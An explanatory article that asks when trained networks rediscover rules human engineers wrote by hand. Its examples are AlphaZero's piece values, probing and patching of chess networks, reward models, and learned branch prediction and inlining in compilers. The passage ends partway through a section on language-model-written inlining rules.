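# When neural networks rediscover the approximations human engineers already chose

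## What it means for a network to rediscover an approximation

Neural networks sometimes learn simplified rules that human engineers had already written by hand. In chess, for example, beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or a bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and programmers long built similar tables into their engines. DeepMind's AlphaZero was trained without such a table or any human games. It started from random settings and played against itself. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used 10,000 of its games to find the piece values that best predicted the winner. With a pawn set at 1, the values were 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. Human tables put the rook between 4.5 and 5.5, so the match is close but not exact.

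Similar resemblances appear in compilers, turbulence simulations, search engines, and models that grade writing or predict people's choices. They are easy to over-interpret, partly because researchers report matches more readily than mismatches, and partly because "the network found the same rule" can mean several things. Which meaning is correct matters because many hand-written rules have known faults, and a network that learns such a rule may also learn its faults.

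### Training, loss and reward

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A chess position or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers, a series of layers transforms the list, and a prediction comes out. The numbers between the layers are called activations.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In supervised learning, people supply pairs of inputs and correct answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists the parts of such a problem as a distribution of pairs, a loss, and a class of functions the learner can pick from. People choose all three, but they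 don't choose the function that training produces.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. It acts, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. AlphaZero, which learns this way, has a network that produces a probability for every legal move and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of the game's final result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and pick a better move than the network would alone. Gradient descent then adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the search's output and its estimates better match the actual results.

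A trained network is often given inputs unlike those it was trained on, a difference known as distribution shift. The chess piece values are subject to a mild form of it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AlphaZero's games do not cover the full diversity of human play and tend to run longer, so values that fit its games may fit human games less well.

Some goals, such as a helpful answer to a question, have no final result to score. Engineers then train a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons how good an answer is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe: train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*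 (2026), the most common way of fitting the reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the answer the person preferred. It depends only on differences between scores, so the reward model learns to rank answers but not to measure their quality on an absolute scale. The last step of the recipe also introduces a distribution shift, because a language model trained to score well may start to write answers unlike any that people compared.

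### Approximation, proxy, rediscovery, shared flaw

An approximation is a rule that takes less computation than the true quantity and comes close to it in most cases. In chess the true quantity is the result under perfect play, which nobody can calculate for most positions. Counting pieces takes a moment and usually identifies the side that is winning.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Proxies and approximations overlap, but more effort generally improves an approximation, which is a rough calculation of the right quantity, while even a perfectly calculated proxy can be the wrong quantity. Lambert calls reward models proxies for the true objective in this sense. However accurately a reward model predicts which answer people will pick, they may not pick the better one.

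A trained network rediscovers a hand-coded rule, meaning one that people wrote out explicitly, when it computes something close to that rule without having been given it. Recall can look like rediscovery, but in recall a model reproduces a known rule because its training data contained descriptions of the rule or outputs from it.

A hand-coded rule and a learned one share a flaw when they make the same error on the same kind of input. For example, a piece count gives a rook five points even when its own pawns shut it in, and a network that overrated the same rook would share that flaw. Agreement on piece values does not establish a shared flaw, because AlphaZero's network takes the whole board as input, and researchers later fitted the five values that ignore position. Average agreement and shared errors in particular cases therefore need separate tests, and tests for shared errors are rarer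 in the literature.

### How strong is the match?

Evidence that a network computes a given rule comes in three strengths. The weakest is agreement in behaviour: on the same inputs, the network and the rule give similar outputs. The chess prices are evidence of this kind. Tomašev and colleagues fitted the formula

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁·pawns + w₂·knights + w₃·bishops + w₄·rooks + w₅·queens)

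where each piece name stands for the difference between the two sides' counts, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They chose the weights with the smallest squared error and divided them by the pawn's. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, came a step closer to the network by fitting a formula of the same form to AlphaZero's own estimate of each position. The prices again settled near the conventional ones. Both fits describe outputs, though. A formula with one slot per type of piece will return one price per type of piece, whether or not the network computes with prices at all.

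Behavioural evidence supports predictions about inputs like those tested, but how far it reaches depends on the test. An offline test checks a model's outputs against stored reference data. An online test checks the model while its outputs feed back into the system it belongs to, so small errors can compound. A model can pass the first and fail the second. No behavioural test can establish which method a model uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, stress that two models with identical outputs may run radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained tiny networks on a single arithmetic task and found that even small changes in settings produced different algorithms for it. Methods that agree on the tested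 inputs can disagree on other inputs, which is where flaws tend to show.

Stronger evidence comes from finding the quantity the rule uses inside the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method, which is to train a simple classifier to predict a property from the network's internal representations. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers then check on new inputs whether that sum tracks the quantity.

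A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to read, but not that the network computed it. For example, McGrath and colleagues could read each side's piece counts from every layer, but also from the raw input. The difference between the two sides' material, however, became readable only after training, and was easier to read in deeper layers, which is better evidence that the network computes it.

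A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property the probe recovers. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on examples whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from those networks about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well as on networks whose training sentences varied in tense. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a negative result, in turn, shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at that place in the network. The property may be in another layer, or encoded nonlinearly.

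To show that a quantity drives the output, researchers have to interfere with it. This is a causal intervention, and there are two common kinds. One removes the quantity. If w is the direction that a probe found and h the list of activations, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h·w / |w|²) w

which deletes the part of h that lies along w, and then looks at whether the network's performance drops. The other kind, patching, runs the network on a second input, copies the relevant part of its activations into the first run, and checks whether the output shifts to match. Removal tests whether the network needs the quantity, while patching tests whether changing the quantity is enough to change the answer.

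Interventions provide the best evidence available, but they have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance after a removal proves little, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way. A large drop can also mislead, because deletion may damage neighbouring information. McGrath and colleagues, who report only correlations, add that changing activations can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. A quantity can also matter without determining the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine, on puzzles where its middle layers had often found the right move but its final output was a different one. The network's look-ahead was readable and causally important in those positions, but later layers overrode it in favour of safer play.

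### Why would they match?

Suppose the match is real. Four different histories could lie behind it, and more than one may hold in the same case.

Engineers and a network may arrive at the same rule because it is close to the best available given limited computing time, noisy data, or a restricted form. If a problem has only one good answer within those limits, engineers and gradient descent can each find it independently. Tomašev and colleagues provide some evidence for this in chess. They retrained AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered sets of rules. In Torpedo chess, where pawns may advance two squares from anywhere on the board, the rook's value fell from 5.63 pawns to 3.58. In a version where pawns can also step sideways, it fell to 2.99. More mobile pawns are worth more, so every other piece is worth fewer of them. The explanation can be tested on other problems by changing the problem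 so that the best rule within the limits changes, then checking whether the learned rule changes with it.

A second possibility is that the network and the engineer were given the same inputs and the same measure of success. These constraints leave few other rules to learn, so the network may arrive at the engineer's rule even if it isn't a good one. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes a comparison in which people and networks sorted items over the same number of trials, with feedback after each one. Both learned a simple rule first and misapplied it to the exceptions. When the simple items came first, the networks' accuracy on exceptions fell to about 22%, well below chance.

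Training a larger network on more data should help to tell these two explanations apart. The larger network ought to stop using the rule if limits produced the match, but if a shared score did, it will meet that score more exactly and may well keep the rule. Another test is to retrain the network with an input the engineer lacked or with a different score. The chess example alone cannot separate the two explanations, because AlphaZero and human players have the same board and are scored on the same results.

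Third, the training data or labels may already have contained the rule. McGrath and colleagues give this as a reason for studying AlphaZero. Earlier networks with human-like concepts had learned from human-made data, and in some cases people had imposed the concepts through the categories they asked for. Reward models are exposed to the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a reward model that then scores confident answers highly has copied a habit of its labellers. The rule can also come from pretrained inputs. Much of what the probes of Ravichander and colleagues recovered came from word representations that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When the team started from random representations instead, accuracy on tense in their simplest model dropped from about 84% to 60%. The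 natural check is to retrain without the suspected source, and self-play is an extreme form of this.

Finally, the model may have recalled the rule from text. This concern applies mainly to language models, which were trained on the manuals, papers and source code in which engineers explain their rules. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses whether its system invented search methods for games or repeated heuristics from the literature on engines such as AlphaZero. It notes that the specific formulas, such as a factor of 1.25 for games with hidden information, did not appear in the prompt. This is a partial defence at best, because the prompt is a small part of the text a language model has processed, and a remembered design can contain a new constant. A better test would use unfamiliar variants of a problem, for which the textbook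 rule gives the wrong answer.

By the definition above, a network that recalls an approximation has not rediscovered it, even if the match is exact. Training on labels that follow a rule is a borderline case, because the network was never told the rule but saw thousands of examples of it.

### What each explanation lets one forecast

How to predict what a network will learn on a problem with no existing rule depends on why networks match engineers. If they match because both find the best answer that takes little computation, one can work out that answer from the problem and its limits and expect a trained network to land near it. If they match because they share inputs and a score, one can list the network's inputs and how its designers will score it, then predict what a competent engineer would build from only that information, including the engineer's likely mistakes.

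The other two explanations don't help in this way, because where no rule exists yet, there are no labels that follow it or text that describes it. Auditing a particular data set is still worth doing because it can show what a particular model will copy, but the result does not carry over to the next problem. For the same reason, even a hundred exact matches don't support the claim that networks converge on engineers' approximations if the matches turn out to be recall.

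The remedy for a shared flaw also depends on its cause. A flaw caused by tight limits should shrink as networks gain capacity and data. A flaw caused by the score will remain, even with more capacity and data, until someone changes the score. A flaw inherited from the labels requires different labels.

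## Chess: piece values and rules of safe play

For most of the history of computer chess, an engine had two parts. A search procedure worked through possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation function scored the positions at the end of them. Programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand as a weighted sum, roughly

score = material + mobility + king safety + threats + passed pawns + space

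where each term is White's figure minus Black's. Mobility measures how freely the pieces can move, king safety how well protected the king is, and threats the attacks on enemy pieces. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn in its way, and space means control of territory. Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the leading open-source engine, gave its terms one set of weights for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and blended the two according to the stage of the game.

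Material usually outweighs everything else in evaluating a chess position. The Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for people who write engines, defines the simplest measure of material as the total value of one side's pieces minus the total value of the other's. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen to the Modenese School of the eighteenth century. Later authors changed them only slightly. Alan Turing valued the bishop at 3.5 and Bobby Fischer valued it at 3.25, while estimates for the queen ranged from 9 to 10.

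AlphaZero's piece values differ from the schoolbook values by about as much as these human tables differ from one another. Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play its 10,000 games at about one second per move, with some randomness in the first 20 half-moves so that the games would differ. The resulting values are rough, and the second decimal place means little, because the rook was worth 5.63 under the normal rules but between 4.76 and 5.37 in five variants that they describe as making no major change to how pieces move.

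### A bishop and a knight for a rook and a pawn

Suppose a player trades a knight and a bishop for a rook and a pawn. The trade is even by the textbook values, since 3 + 3 = 6 and 5 + 1 = 6. By the AlphaZero values, the player gives up 3.05 + 3.33 = 6.38 and receives 5.63 + 1 = 6.63, a gain of a quarter of a pawn.

Strong players' games support neither answer. Kaufman (1999), in *The Evaluation of Material Imbalances*, started with nearly 300,000 games in which both players were rated at least 2300, the standard for a master's title. He selected games where a given imbalance lasted for three full moves and compared the players' results with those their ratings predicted. He found that a bishop and a knight were worth a rook and one and a half pawns, so a player who trades them for a rook and one pawn is half a pawn short.

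| Source of prices | Bishop + knight | Rook + pawn | Who gains from the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 6 | 6 | Nobody |
| AlphaZero's games | 6.38 | 6.63 | Rook's side, by 0.25 |
| Masters' games | rook + 1.5 pawns | rook + 1 pawn | Bishop and knight's side, by 0.5 |

On this trade, the AlphaZero piece values miss Kaufman's figure by three quarters of a pawn, compared with half a pawn for the textbook values.

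The error can be larger in a real game. Beginners often capture the pawn next to Black's castled king with a knight. Black's rook takes the knight, White's bishop takes the rook, and Black's king takes the bishop. The trade is even by the schoolbook values, but Kaufman's averages put Black a pawn and a quarter ahead. The knight and bishop are worth a rook and one and a half pawns. Black also keeps both bishops, which adds half a pawn, and the queens and other rooks are still on the board, which adds a quarter. White would need two and a quarter pawns with the rook to be even, but has only one. The chess teacher Dan Heisman, in notes on a reprint of Kaufman's article, thinks White is worse off still, because White also loses several moves in the trade and Black's pieces gain a route to the white king.

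Chess programmers knew about this fault long before AlphaZero. Turnmire (2001), in *Piece Values in Chess Programs (Larry Kaufman)*, quotes a 1989 article that called this trade the "most glaring problem" with the schoolbook piece values, which most chess computers used at the time. Programmers responded by adding correction terms for particular combinations of pieces, such as the imbalance term in Stockfish 8.

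A list of five piece values cannot express such corrections. Kaufman found that a bishop is worth more when its partner is still on the board, and that a rook gains value as pawns and other rooks disappear. A single value for each piece averages over these cases. AlphaZero's games run longer than human games, so they probably contain more positions with few pawns and pieces left, which may be why the fitted value for the rook was high.

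AlphaZero's network is not bound by the five piece values, so we can't infer from them whether it misjudges the trade. One could test this directly by giving the network many positions with this imbalance and comparing its estimates with the results.

### Stockfish's terms inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for the terms of a hand-coded evaluation function. They took their reference values from Stockfish 8, whose code returns a number for each term in any position. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They then computed every concept for positions drawn from 100,000 human games and recorded AlphaZero's activations on the same positions.

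Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations. With that many inputs, an ordinary linear probe could fit coincidences in its training data, so the team used sparse probes. For a concept with value c and activations z, they chose the weights w and constant b that minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of w and b)

The second part is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a few activations. The team scored each probe on 30,000 unseen positions using r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw board instead of activations and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

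For Stockfish's total score, r² was very low early in AlphaZero's million-step training run and began to climb after about 16,000 steps. After 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, and it levelled off at 128,000.

That is a close match for a network that never saw a human game or a line of Stockfish's code, but it's weaker evidence of a shared method than it may seem. Any two competent evaluations will agree on most positions, because both track who is winning. The individual terms are more informative. Probes could recover many of them well, including some complicated ones, but did poorly on several concepts that involve pawns. The team suspects that sparse probes are badly suited to pawns, which are spread over many squares.

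Stockfish's material and imbalance terms were easiest to read in AlphaZero's early layers and much harder to read in its later ones, while the plain difference in piece counts became clearer with depth. These results are compatible because Stockfish's material evaluation also includes adjustments that depend on the position. AlphaZero's later layers seem to keep a tally of pieces but adjust it differently, which fits what earlier analysts concluded from its play. The later layers could also hold Stockfish's version in a form that a linear probe can't read.

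The probe's largest errors also followed a pattern. Among the positions where its prediction was furthest from Stockfish's total score, 12 had predictions that favoured White too much, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to how the two programs search. Stockfish keeps searching until a sequence of captures is over, so its evaluation function can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

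The team used six Stockfish terms to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result at many points in training. Material began to matter at around 16,000 steps, and king safety, mobility and threats from 32,000. When the team used piece counts alone, the fitted piece values reached the familiar ones after 128,000 steps.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, gave a similar account without seeing these numbers. The team gave him random samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions of the network. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges. In his view, the versions from 32,000 and 64,000 steps differed mostly in king safety, and the version from 128,000 steps was much better at predicting which attacks would work.

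A second training run, from a different random start, produced the same concepts in much the same order. Opening moves were less consistent. In one well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs settled on one reply and two on another, each with a probability above 85%. Chess theory regards the two replies as about equally good. If the match with human concepts comes from the structure of chess and not from an accident of training, one would expect separate runs to learn the same concepts but sometimes choose different moves of similar strength.

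All of this evidence is correlational, and changing one concept at a time to test for causes is hard in chess. For example, removing a queen that shields its king from attack also puts the king in check.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The probes could also detect from AlphaZero's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and they did so more accurately in later layers. A weighted sum of static features lacks this information. The network was therefore doing a little look-ahead before any search began.

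Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) later tested this causally in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained the same way as AlphaZero. They took puzzles with a single best line and altered each board slightly so that the best move changed. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the destination square of the player's second move had an outsized effect on the engine's choice of first move. They also found a component that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move.

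*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the effect further, to the seventh move of a sequence, counting both sides' moves. The evidence at that distance is thin, because a probe does only somewhat better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz also found signs that the network considers alternative lines. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made it choose the other.

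So Leela's network contains a real calculation as well as rules of thumb, and the two can disagree.

### Solutions that the last layer overrides

Sandmann and colleagues studied these disagreements by reading a move out of every layer. For each layer, they switched off what the later layers add and ran the network's output stage on what was left. In one puzzle, the early layers gave greedy captures, a later one gave a check, and the last gave the correct move, a knight sacrifice.

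Overall, deeper layers play better. In a tournament between the layers, the middle ones played at a rating of about 1,000 to 1,100, roughly a beginner's level. The second-to-last layer reached 1,670 and the complete network 2,268.

The team then collected 8,648 positions in which an earlier layer gave the right move and the complete network did not. They kept only positions in which the network found the rest of the solution with high confidence once the first correct move was played. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and nearly half ended in checkmate. In about two thirds, the network instead chose a quiet move, one without a capture or a check. Even in these positions, probes could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and removing the component that Jenner's team had found made the correct move less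 likely. In 97% of the positions, the network's estimate of the result was also higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

To find out what was overriding the solution, the team turned to Stockfish 8's hand-written terms. For each layer and each term c, they calculated

preference for c = sum over legal moves of P(move) × (c after the move − c before it)

where P(move) is the probability that the layer gives to the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

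The team then tested whether this caution was the cause. They worked out which change in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it at the second-to-last layer. With that change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles, far more than with random changes of the same size.

This is good causal evidence that caution suppresses correct solutions, but the 71.7% probably overstates how often caution alone was the cause. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and made it fail 129 that it used to get right. The change seems to make play bolder in general, and bold play helps in puzzles.

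The more often Leela's search visits a move in training, the more probability the network learns to give it. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the 8,648 positions to check whether this objective favored the cautious move. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so the objective favored the right move where the network got it wrong. Positions like these had most likely never come up in training, and the network applied a habit that works in ordinary games but fails here. More training on sharp positions might correct this without any change to the objective. Engineers would need a different remedy if the objective itself had favored the cautious move.

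Removing the last layer would not help either. The complete network is about 600 rating points stronger than the network without it, and the last layer makes the search more efficient on puzzles that the network already solves. In actual play, the search also recovers most of the lost solutions if it has enough time, although the last layer makes them slower to find.

Hand-coded evaluation functions have a similar weakness. A material count scores a sacrifice as a loss until the search reaches the resulting gain, and a king-safety term penalises an attack that leaves one's own king exposed. Leela's late layers err in the same direction on the same kind of position. This does not establish a shared flaw, because Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's terms only to measure caution and did not check whether Stockfish's evaluation would choose the same wrong moves. They also ran their causal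 tests on only one network, though they found overridden solutions in several others.

### What replaced the hand-written evaluation

The strongest engines no longer use a hand-written evaluation. Stockfish added a neural network in August 2020 and at first kept the old evaluation alongside it. The network's design came from shogi, or Japanese chess, and is fast enough to run inside a conventional search. In 2021 Stockfish 14 introduced a larger network. Its developers said it handled large material imbalances better and could specialise for different phases of the game. Fixed piece values are weak in both areas. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation in February 2024.

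Engineers still choose the network's inputs. In Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, they expanded those inputs to include information about threats. Threats had been one of Stockfish 8's hand-written terms, but the network now learns how much weight to give them. Stockfish 19, released later in 2026 with another new network design, is up to 44 rating points stronger than Stockfish 18. Its developers say that it consistently comes first in engine championships.

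These engines also make it possible to ask what a particular piece is worth in a particular position. Tang and colleagues define its value as

value of piece = evaluation of the position − evaluation with the piece removed

and used Stockfish 17 to calculate more than 12 million such values from grandmaster games. They then trained small networks to predict them. A network that knew only the type, colour and square of the piece was off by 0.78 pawns on average in the 2023 tournament games. One that also received a summary of the whole board was off by 0.65, an improvement of 16%. On Magnus Carlsen's games, which include many fast online ones, the improvement was about 13%.

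One example compares two black bishops on the same square in different games. White's pawns block the first bishop's diagonal, while the second supports an attack along an open diagonal. Removal values run higher than textbook piece values, so only the difference between the two bishops matters. Without the board as input, the network valued both bishops at 5.4 pawns. With the board as input, it valued the blocked bishop at 4.5 and the active one at 9.5. Even so, its average error of 0.65 pawns is larger than the half pawn at stake when a player trades a bishop and a knight for a rook and a pawn.

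## Compilers: predicting branches and deciding what to inline

A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. Many of its choices depend on how the program will behave, but it usually has to make them before the program has run.

One of these choices concerns branches, the points where a program goes one way or another depending on a test, such as an "if" statement. Processors start work on upcoming instructions before they know which way the program will go, and a wrong guess loses time, up to ten clock cycles on some chips of the early 1990s. A compiler that can predict the likelier direction can arrange the code to suit it. Another choice is inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body. Inlining saves the time spent making the call and often allows further simplification, but the copies can make the program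 larger.

Engineers can avoid predicting branches by running the program, recording which way each branch goes, and compiling again with that record, called a profile. This takes time, and they have to repeat it when the program changes. Compilers therefore also need rules that work from the code alone.

### Seven rules for branches

Ball and Larus (1993), in *Branch Prediction For Free*, gave a set of such rules and tested them on 23 C and Fortran programs. For a branch that controls a loop, they predicted that the loop would repeat. This was wrong 12% of the time on average, compared with 8% for a perfect static predictor, which always picks the direction that each branch takes more often. For all other branches, they tried seven rules in a fixed order and used the first that applied.

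| Rule, in order of use | Prediction | Errors when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | A pointer is not null, and two pointers differ | 41% |
| Call | The program avoids the path with a function call | 22% |
| Opcode | An integer tested against zero is positive, and two fractional numbers are not equal | 16% |
| Return | The program avoids the path that leaves the function | 28% |
| Store | The program avoids the path that writes to memory | 45% |
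| Loop | The program enters a loop instead of skipping it | 25% |
| Guard | The program takes the path that uses the value just tested | 38% |

A rule about what lies on a path applies only if one path has the property and the other lacks it. The following C function, which finds the largest number in a list, shows the rules at work:

```c
double largest(struct list *p) {
    if (p == NULL) {
        report("no list");
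        return 0;
    }
    double max = p->item[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < p->length; i++)
        if (p->item[i] > max)
            max = p->item[i];
    return max;
}
```

The first test checks whether the pointer p, a memory address, is null, meaning that there is no list. The pointer rule applies at once and predicts that p is not null. The call and return rules would have given the same prediction, because the path for a missing list calls a function and then returns. So would the guard rule, because the other path uses p. The loop rule either gives the same prediction or does not apply, depending on how the compiler arranges the loop. The opcode and store rules do not apply.

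The compiler predicts that the loop will repeat. The test inside the loop is harder to predict. If the compiler writes each new maximum to memory, the store rule predicts that the program will skip the update, which is usually right. If the compiler keeps the maximum in a register, a storage slot inside the processor, only the guard rule applies. It predicts an update every time because the update uses the number just tested. That is usually wrong, since in a list of 1,000 numbers in random order, the maximum changes on average only six or seven times after the first number.

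Ball and Larus found this failure in tomcatv, a Fortran program that generates meshes. Two tests of this kind accounted for 99% of its non-loop branches. The guard rule mispredicted them, but the store rule, which came earlier in the order, predicted them correctly.

Together, the seven rules, with a random guess where none applied, mispredicted 26% of non-loop branches. Guessing alone mispredicted about 50%, and the perfect predictor 10%. With loop branches included, the error rate was 20%.

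Ball and Larus wrote these rules by hand, using measurements as well as intuition. They expected programs to take the path with a call, since calls do useful work, but found the opposite because many conditional calls handle rare events such as errors. They tried the store rule "more out of curiosity than intuition", discarded other rules that failed, and compared all 5,040 possible orders of the rules on their test programs. The rules were already fitted to data, so a trained model could match them simply because programs behave this way.

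### What the learned branch predictors used

In 1997 Calder, Grunwald and colleagues, in *Evidence-Based Static Branch Prediction Using Machine Learning*, trained a small neural network and a decision tree on the same problem. A decision tree asks a series of questions about a branch, each depending on the last answer, until it reaches a prediction. The team described every branch by 30 features, such as the type of instruction, whether a path leads out of a loop, and whether it contains a call. They then ran 43 C and Fortran programs to see which way the branches went. The network learned to minimise

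error = sum over branches of n × [y(1 − t) + t(1 − y)]

where n is the branch's share of all branches executed, t is the fraction of times the program took it, and y is the network's output, between 0 and 1. To test each program, the team trained on the others in the same language.

The network was wrong 20% of the time and the tree 21%. Ball and Larus's rules, which the team rewrote for a different processor, were wrong 25% of the time, and the perfect predictor 8%. When trained on only eight C programs, the models had done no better than the rules.

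Most of the tree's advantage came from library code, the standard routines that many programs share. The tree mispredicted 21% of library branches, compared with 35% for the rules. On the programs' own branches, the tree mispredicted 22% and the rules 23%. Since the same library routines could appear in both the training and the test programs, part of the gain may have come from learning those particular routines rather than better general rules.

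To find out which cues mattered, Calder and colleagues trained trees on one feature at a time. The feature recording the programming language is useless when every program is in C, so its error rate of 36.3% serves as a baseline. The error fell to 32.1% with a feature recording whether the path taken when the test succeeds exits a loop, and to 34.8% with one recording whether that path contains a call. The call feature gave no improvement in Fortran, where the hand-coded call rule also did badly, with a 44% error rate against 23% in C. The guard rule's cue did not beat the baseline in either language.

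The trees could use some of the same cues as the rules, mainly loops and calls. They also used details that a person might have left out. The most useful feature in C programs was the kind of instruction that ends the first block of code on the path taken when the test succeeds. Conditional branches were the most common of these instructions and helped most, but seven other kinds also contributed. This evidence is only about the trees, because the team did not examine what the network had learned.

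The team knew the rules when they chose the features and took some of the features from them, which makes the match in cues less impressive. A feature that records whether a path contains a call already supplies half of the call rule, so the model only has to learn which path programs usually take. Learning this is not trivial, given that Ball and Larus had first expected the opposite, but it is far less than finding the cue in raw code. The choice of features can also rule out a match. None of the 30 features recorded a write to memory, so neither model could have learned the store rule in its original form.

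On tomcatv the rules and the tree made the same mistake. The new processor's version of the program had no write to memory after the two crucial tests, so the guard rule was applied to them and was wrong. The rules and the tree each had an error rate of 44% on the program, while the network's was 1%. This match is poor evidence that the tree had learned the guard rule, because a much cruder rule, which looks only at whether a branch jumps backward or forward in the code, also had an error rate of 44%. When nearly all of the result depends on two branches, several methods can fail together for different reasons. Calder and colleagues found that only five of the other 19 Fortran programs were useful for training a tree to predict tomcatv's branches.

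Later work kept much of this approach. *VESPA Static Profiling for Binary Optimization* started from the same feature list, then dropped some entries, adapted others and added new ones. In *Profile Guided Optimization without Profiles*, Rotem and Cummins (2021) trained decision trees for LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework. Their 54 features again included hand-picked cues such as loops and returns. LLVM still had a pointer rule, which was right on only 56% of the branches it handled.

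The trees placed 75% of unseen branches in the correct one of 11 probability classes. The test programs ran 1.6% faster on average, ranging from 7% slower to 16% faster. Rotem and Cummins chose trees partly because people can read them, but did not report which cues the trees used.

Alovisi (2020) learned numerical representations of LLVM's internal code, as language researchers do for words. The resulting predictor made fewer errors than every hand-coded rule it was compared with, but programs ran no faster on average. Neither result shows which rule the model learned.

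### Google's learned inliner

LLVM's hand-coded inliner estimates how much code a function would add after inlining, allowing for simplifications when some of the inputs are constants, and inlines the call if the estimate is below a threshold. The threshold depends on factors such as how often the call runs. It is higher for functions that have only one block of code or many vector instructions, which process several numbers at once.

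Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, replaced this decision with a small neural network whose aim was to make programs smaller. It received 11 numbers:

- for the calling function and for the function it calls, the number of code blocks, the number of blocks that run only under some condition, and the number of uses
- for the call itself, its position in the network of calls, the number of constant inputs, and an estimate of its cost
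- for the whole unit of code, the number of functions and the number of calls between them

Trofin and colleagues describe this as roughly the information available to the existing hand-coded rule. The cost estimate goes further than the branch features did, because it gives the network a version of that rule's central quantity.

Ideally, the reward for inlining one call would be

reward = caller's size before − caller's size after + size of the called function, if the compiler can now delete it

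The compiler cannot measure these sizes while it is still inlining, so the team rewarded the total reduction in the size of the finished code instead. The team first trained the network to imitate LLVM's own inlining decisions, then used reinforcement learning to improve it by trial and error.

On a Google search application with more than 28,000 units of code, the trained network produced code 4.95% smaller than the hand-coded rule did. A larger network, trained by randomly varying its weights and keeping the changes that helped, produced code 5.94% smaller. The networks also reduced the size of other programs, and still did so on versions from four months later.

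These gains show that the network departs from the hand-coded rule on at least some calls, since identical decisions would have produced identical code, but they don't show which calls. Trofin and colleagues deliberately gave up human comprehensibility as a goal, and there appears to be no later study of how the network makes its decisions. Even a close match with LLVM's rule would be weak evidence of rediscovery, because the network began by copying that rule. We can conclude only that training improved on a copy of the engineers' rule, using inputs the engineers had chosen.

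The smaller network has only two hidden layers, with 40 and 20 units, so examining it more closely would not take much work. Researchers could vary one input at a time, see when the network's decision changes, and compare the results with LLVM's. Repeating the training from random settings would then show how much of any match came from the imitation.

### Inlining rules written by a language model

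Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the inlining rule as ordinary, human-readable code. The model proposes a rule, and the system builds LLVM with it, measures the result on real programs, and returns the score to guide the next proposal. A separate tuner can adjust the numbers in the rule. The search started from a rule that never inlines anything.

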